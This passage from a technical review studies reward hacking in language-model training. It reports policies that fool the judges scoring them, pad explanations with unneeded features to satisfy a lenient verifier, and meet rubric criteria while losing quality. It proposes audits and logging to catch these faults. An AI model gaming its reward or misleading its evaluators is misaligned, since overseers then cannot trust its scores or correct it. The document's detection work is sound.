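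A third judge, GPT-4.1, did no better. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from a baseline model, this eight-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, and the benchmark used different prompts and a different scoring method. A second judge can therefore reveal that a policy has exploited one judge's particular weaknesses, but it may miss outputs that mislead many judges.

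The way the small judges were trained may partly explain this. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without the reference judge's reasoning, the policies fooled only the judge that trained them, and their scores from the reference judge fell. A small judge that imitated the reference judge more closely may also have picked up more of its weaknesses, which the policy could then find. This would not explain why the policy also fooled GPT-4.1.

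### Faulty verifiers measured against an exact one

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task for which a program can compute the correct reward, which isn't possible for most tasks that need a judge. The policy explains why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent, and names the features of the situation that decided the outcome. Ten features give 124,416 possible situations, few enough for a program to work out exactly which features mattered in each. The exact reward is an F1 score that compares the named features with those that mattered, with small deductions for excessive length or a wrong decision.

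The team trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each of several faulty verifiers. The exact verifier also scored every response, but its scores did not affect training. Before training, the model's exact score on held-out cases was 0.731. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two random seeds.

| Source of the training reward | Exact score after training | Steps with no learning signal |
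|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 26 |
| Verifier with one access rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Checks whether the named features are enough | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Checks only for missing features | 0.692 | 75 |

The verifier that checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision could not detect unnecessary ones. The policy learned to name more features, and one late response listed eight when only three mattered. By the end of the first run, the faulty verifier gave the held-out explanations an average score of 0.940, while their exact score had fallen to 0.667.

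The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every response a reward of 1, because nearly every response stated the right decision. As a result, the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. A developer could detect this during training by recording how many groups have identical rewards.

The judge did no measurable harm. Its one run ended at 0.865, compared with an average of 0.871 for the exact verifier. This is compatible with the experiments with reasoning judges, because here the judge only had to identify which features an explanation named, and a program computed the reward from its list. Training also stopped after 150 steps, far fewer than the other policies took before their scores began to rise quickly.

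Arunkumar and colleagues also tested the verifiers without training a policy. They prepared explanations with known exact scores and measured how often each verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. The verifier that checked only the decision was wrong 50.4 percent of the time, no better than chance. The one that checked whether the features were enough was wrong 20.8 percent of the time. Two verifiers that each lacked one rule, either the least or the most influential, were wrong 2 to 4 percent of the time.

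In the audit, verifiers whose scores were too high on average did about 2.3 times as much damage as those whose scores were too low, for the same amount of misranking that reached the update. This matches the programming experiments of Rad and colleagues, in which false positives did more harm than false negatives.

The damage was smaller in another implementation. The team ran ten repeats of the test with the verifier that could not detect unnecessary features, using different software and two base models. The policy trained with this verifier always did worse than the one trained with exact rewards, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with an average of 0.22 in the original runs. In three of the repeats, the difference was within two standard errors of zero. This kind of audit seems better at identifying a dangerous verifier than at predicting how much harm it will do.

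For essays or medical advice, a developer could run a similar audit with human-ranked pairs of responses. The pairs should include deliberate faults, such as padding and empty answers, because a sample of ordinary responses may contain none of the outputs the policy later learns to produce. A single overall score can also hide the damage. On 80 cases from real access policies, the model that had learned to name too many features got the highest F1 score of the models tested, even though its precision tied for the lowest.

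### What would have caught each fault

Only the first fault in this table is one that a check of the verdict can detect.

| Fault | What would have caught it |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure failures recorded as 0 | The reward verifier |
| Empty answers and kernels that skip the computation | A check on the response before judging |
| Responses that please only the training judge | A second judge on held-out prompts |
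| Explanations with unnecessary features | An audit of the verifier before training |
| Responses that mislead several judges | Nothing in the reward verifier |
| A rubric that omits what matters | Nothing in the reward verifier |

The last fault can occur even when the judge applies the rubric well. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of medical rubrics in which the share of newly credited criteria that a weak judge got wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet other judges, comparing responses without the rubric, preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent of prompts. The policy had learned to satisfy the criteria at the expense of qualities that the rubric did not mention.

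Someone has to read the responses to find the faults in the last two rows. If the reward suddenly starts rising faster, as it did after 700 steps with the reasoning judges, that is a good reason to read a sample. Automated reading may also help. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an auditing agent that was blind to the judge flagged all six runs with reward hacking.

### What to log

A training program should store the status of each judgment separately from the reward. The status can show whether the judge scored the response, the response failed a check before judging, the judge's output was invalid, or the connection failed. The record should also include the prompt type, response length, training step, number of attempts and reason for any failure.

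Recording each prompt's type shows whether a fault affects one kind of task. In the iCoder-27B run, a limit on prompt length removed few training examples but more than two thirds of the validation tasks from one benchmark. The run continued normally, and the reported score covered only the shortest tasks. A reward verifier that discards failures can likewise remove a large share of the prompts with long source passages, so the developer should track what share of each prompt type remains.

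Prompts on which every response gets 0 need a separate check. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, warns that a task no attempt solves may have a broken verifier. The most common cause was a mistake shared by the reference solution and the verifier, so the reference passed while every correct answer failed. The developers trust an all-zero result only after an independent check that substitutes the expected answer into the original problem. When the verifier is a judge model, the first step is to find out whether the zeros are scores from the judge or failed calls recorded as 0.

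Response length matters because quality often varies with it. Across tens of thousands of iCoder-27B responses, the average reward was about 0.27 for the shortest and 0.02 for those near the length limit, many of which were repetitive. Engineers could use the log to check whether a judge fails mainly on responses like these, for which a zero is more accurate than a mask.

A server fault can raise the invalid rate, usually suddenly and for every type of prompt, with connection errors. The rate can also rise because the policy writes more of the kinds of responses on which the judge was already likely to fail. Suppose the judge fails on 1 percent of short responses and 10 percent of long ones. If the share of long responses grows from 10 to 60 percent, the overall invalid rate rises from 1.9 to 6.4 percent, although the rate for each length stays the same. If the rate rises even among responses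 of similar length to the same type of prompt, either the judge or some other feature of the responses has changed.

To tell these apart, a developer can save some responses from early in training and have the current judge score them again. If the judge still returns valid scores for the old responses but fails on new ones, the failures come from a change in what the policy writes. If the responses it fails on are becoming more common and independent ratings show that they are poor, the policy may be learning to make the judge fail. None of the teams here reports seeing this, so the concern rests only on the mathematics of masking.

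The meaning of the trend also depends on what the program does when the judge fails. Masking and a fallback reward of 0.5 both favour poor responses, so under either one a rising failure rate may come from the policy. Under zero-filling, a rising rate usually points more towards a fault in the judge or the server. A falling rate under zero-filling can also be a warning, because the policy may be avoiding good responses that the judge can't handle.

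A small change in the invalid rate is easy to see across all calls but hard to see for a rare type of prompt. With 2,048 independent calls per step, an invalid rate of 2 percent gives about 41 failures, and that number typically varies by about 6 by chance. A rise to 3 percent, or 61 failures, would be visible in a single step. A prompt type that makes up 5 percent of the calls would have only about two failures per step, so the developer would need to combine about 20 steps to see the same change. It would take more steps if failures cluster by group.

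The procedures for iCoder-27B stop the run when too large a share of responses has no verdict. A judge-based system could set such a limit for each type of prompt as well as for the whole run. If the judge failed on every response to a type that made up 2 percent of the data, the overall share without a verdict would rise by at most 2 percentage points, and a 5 percent limit on the whole run might never stop it.
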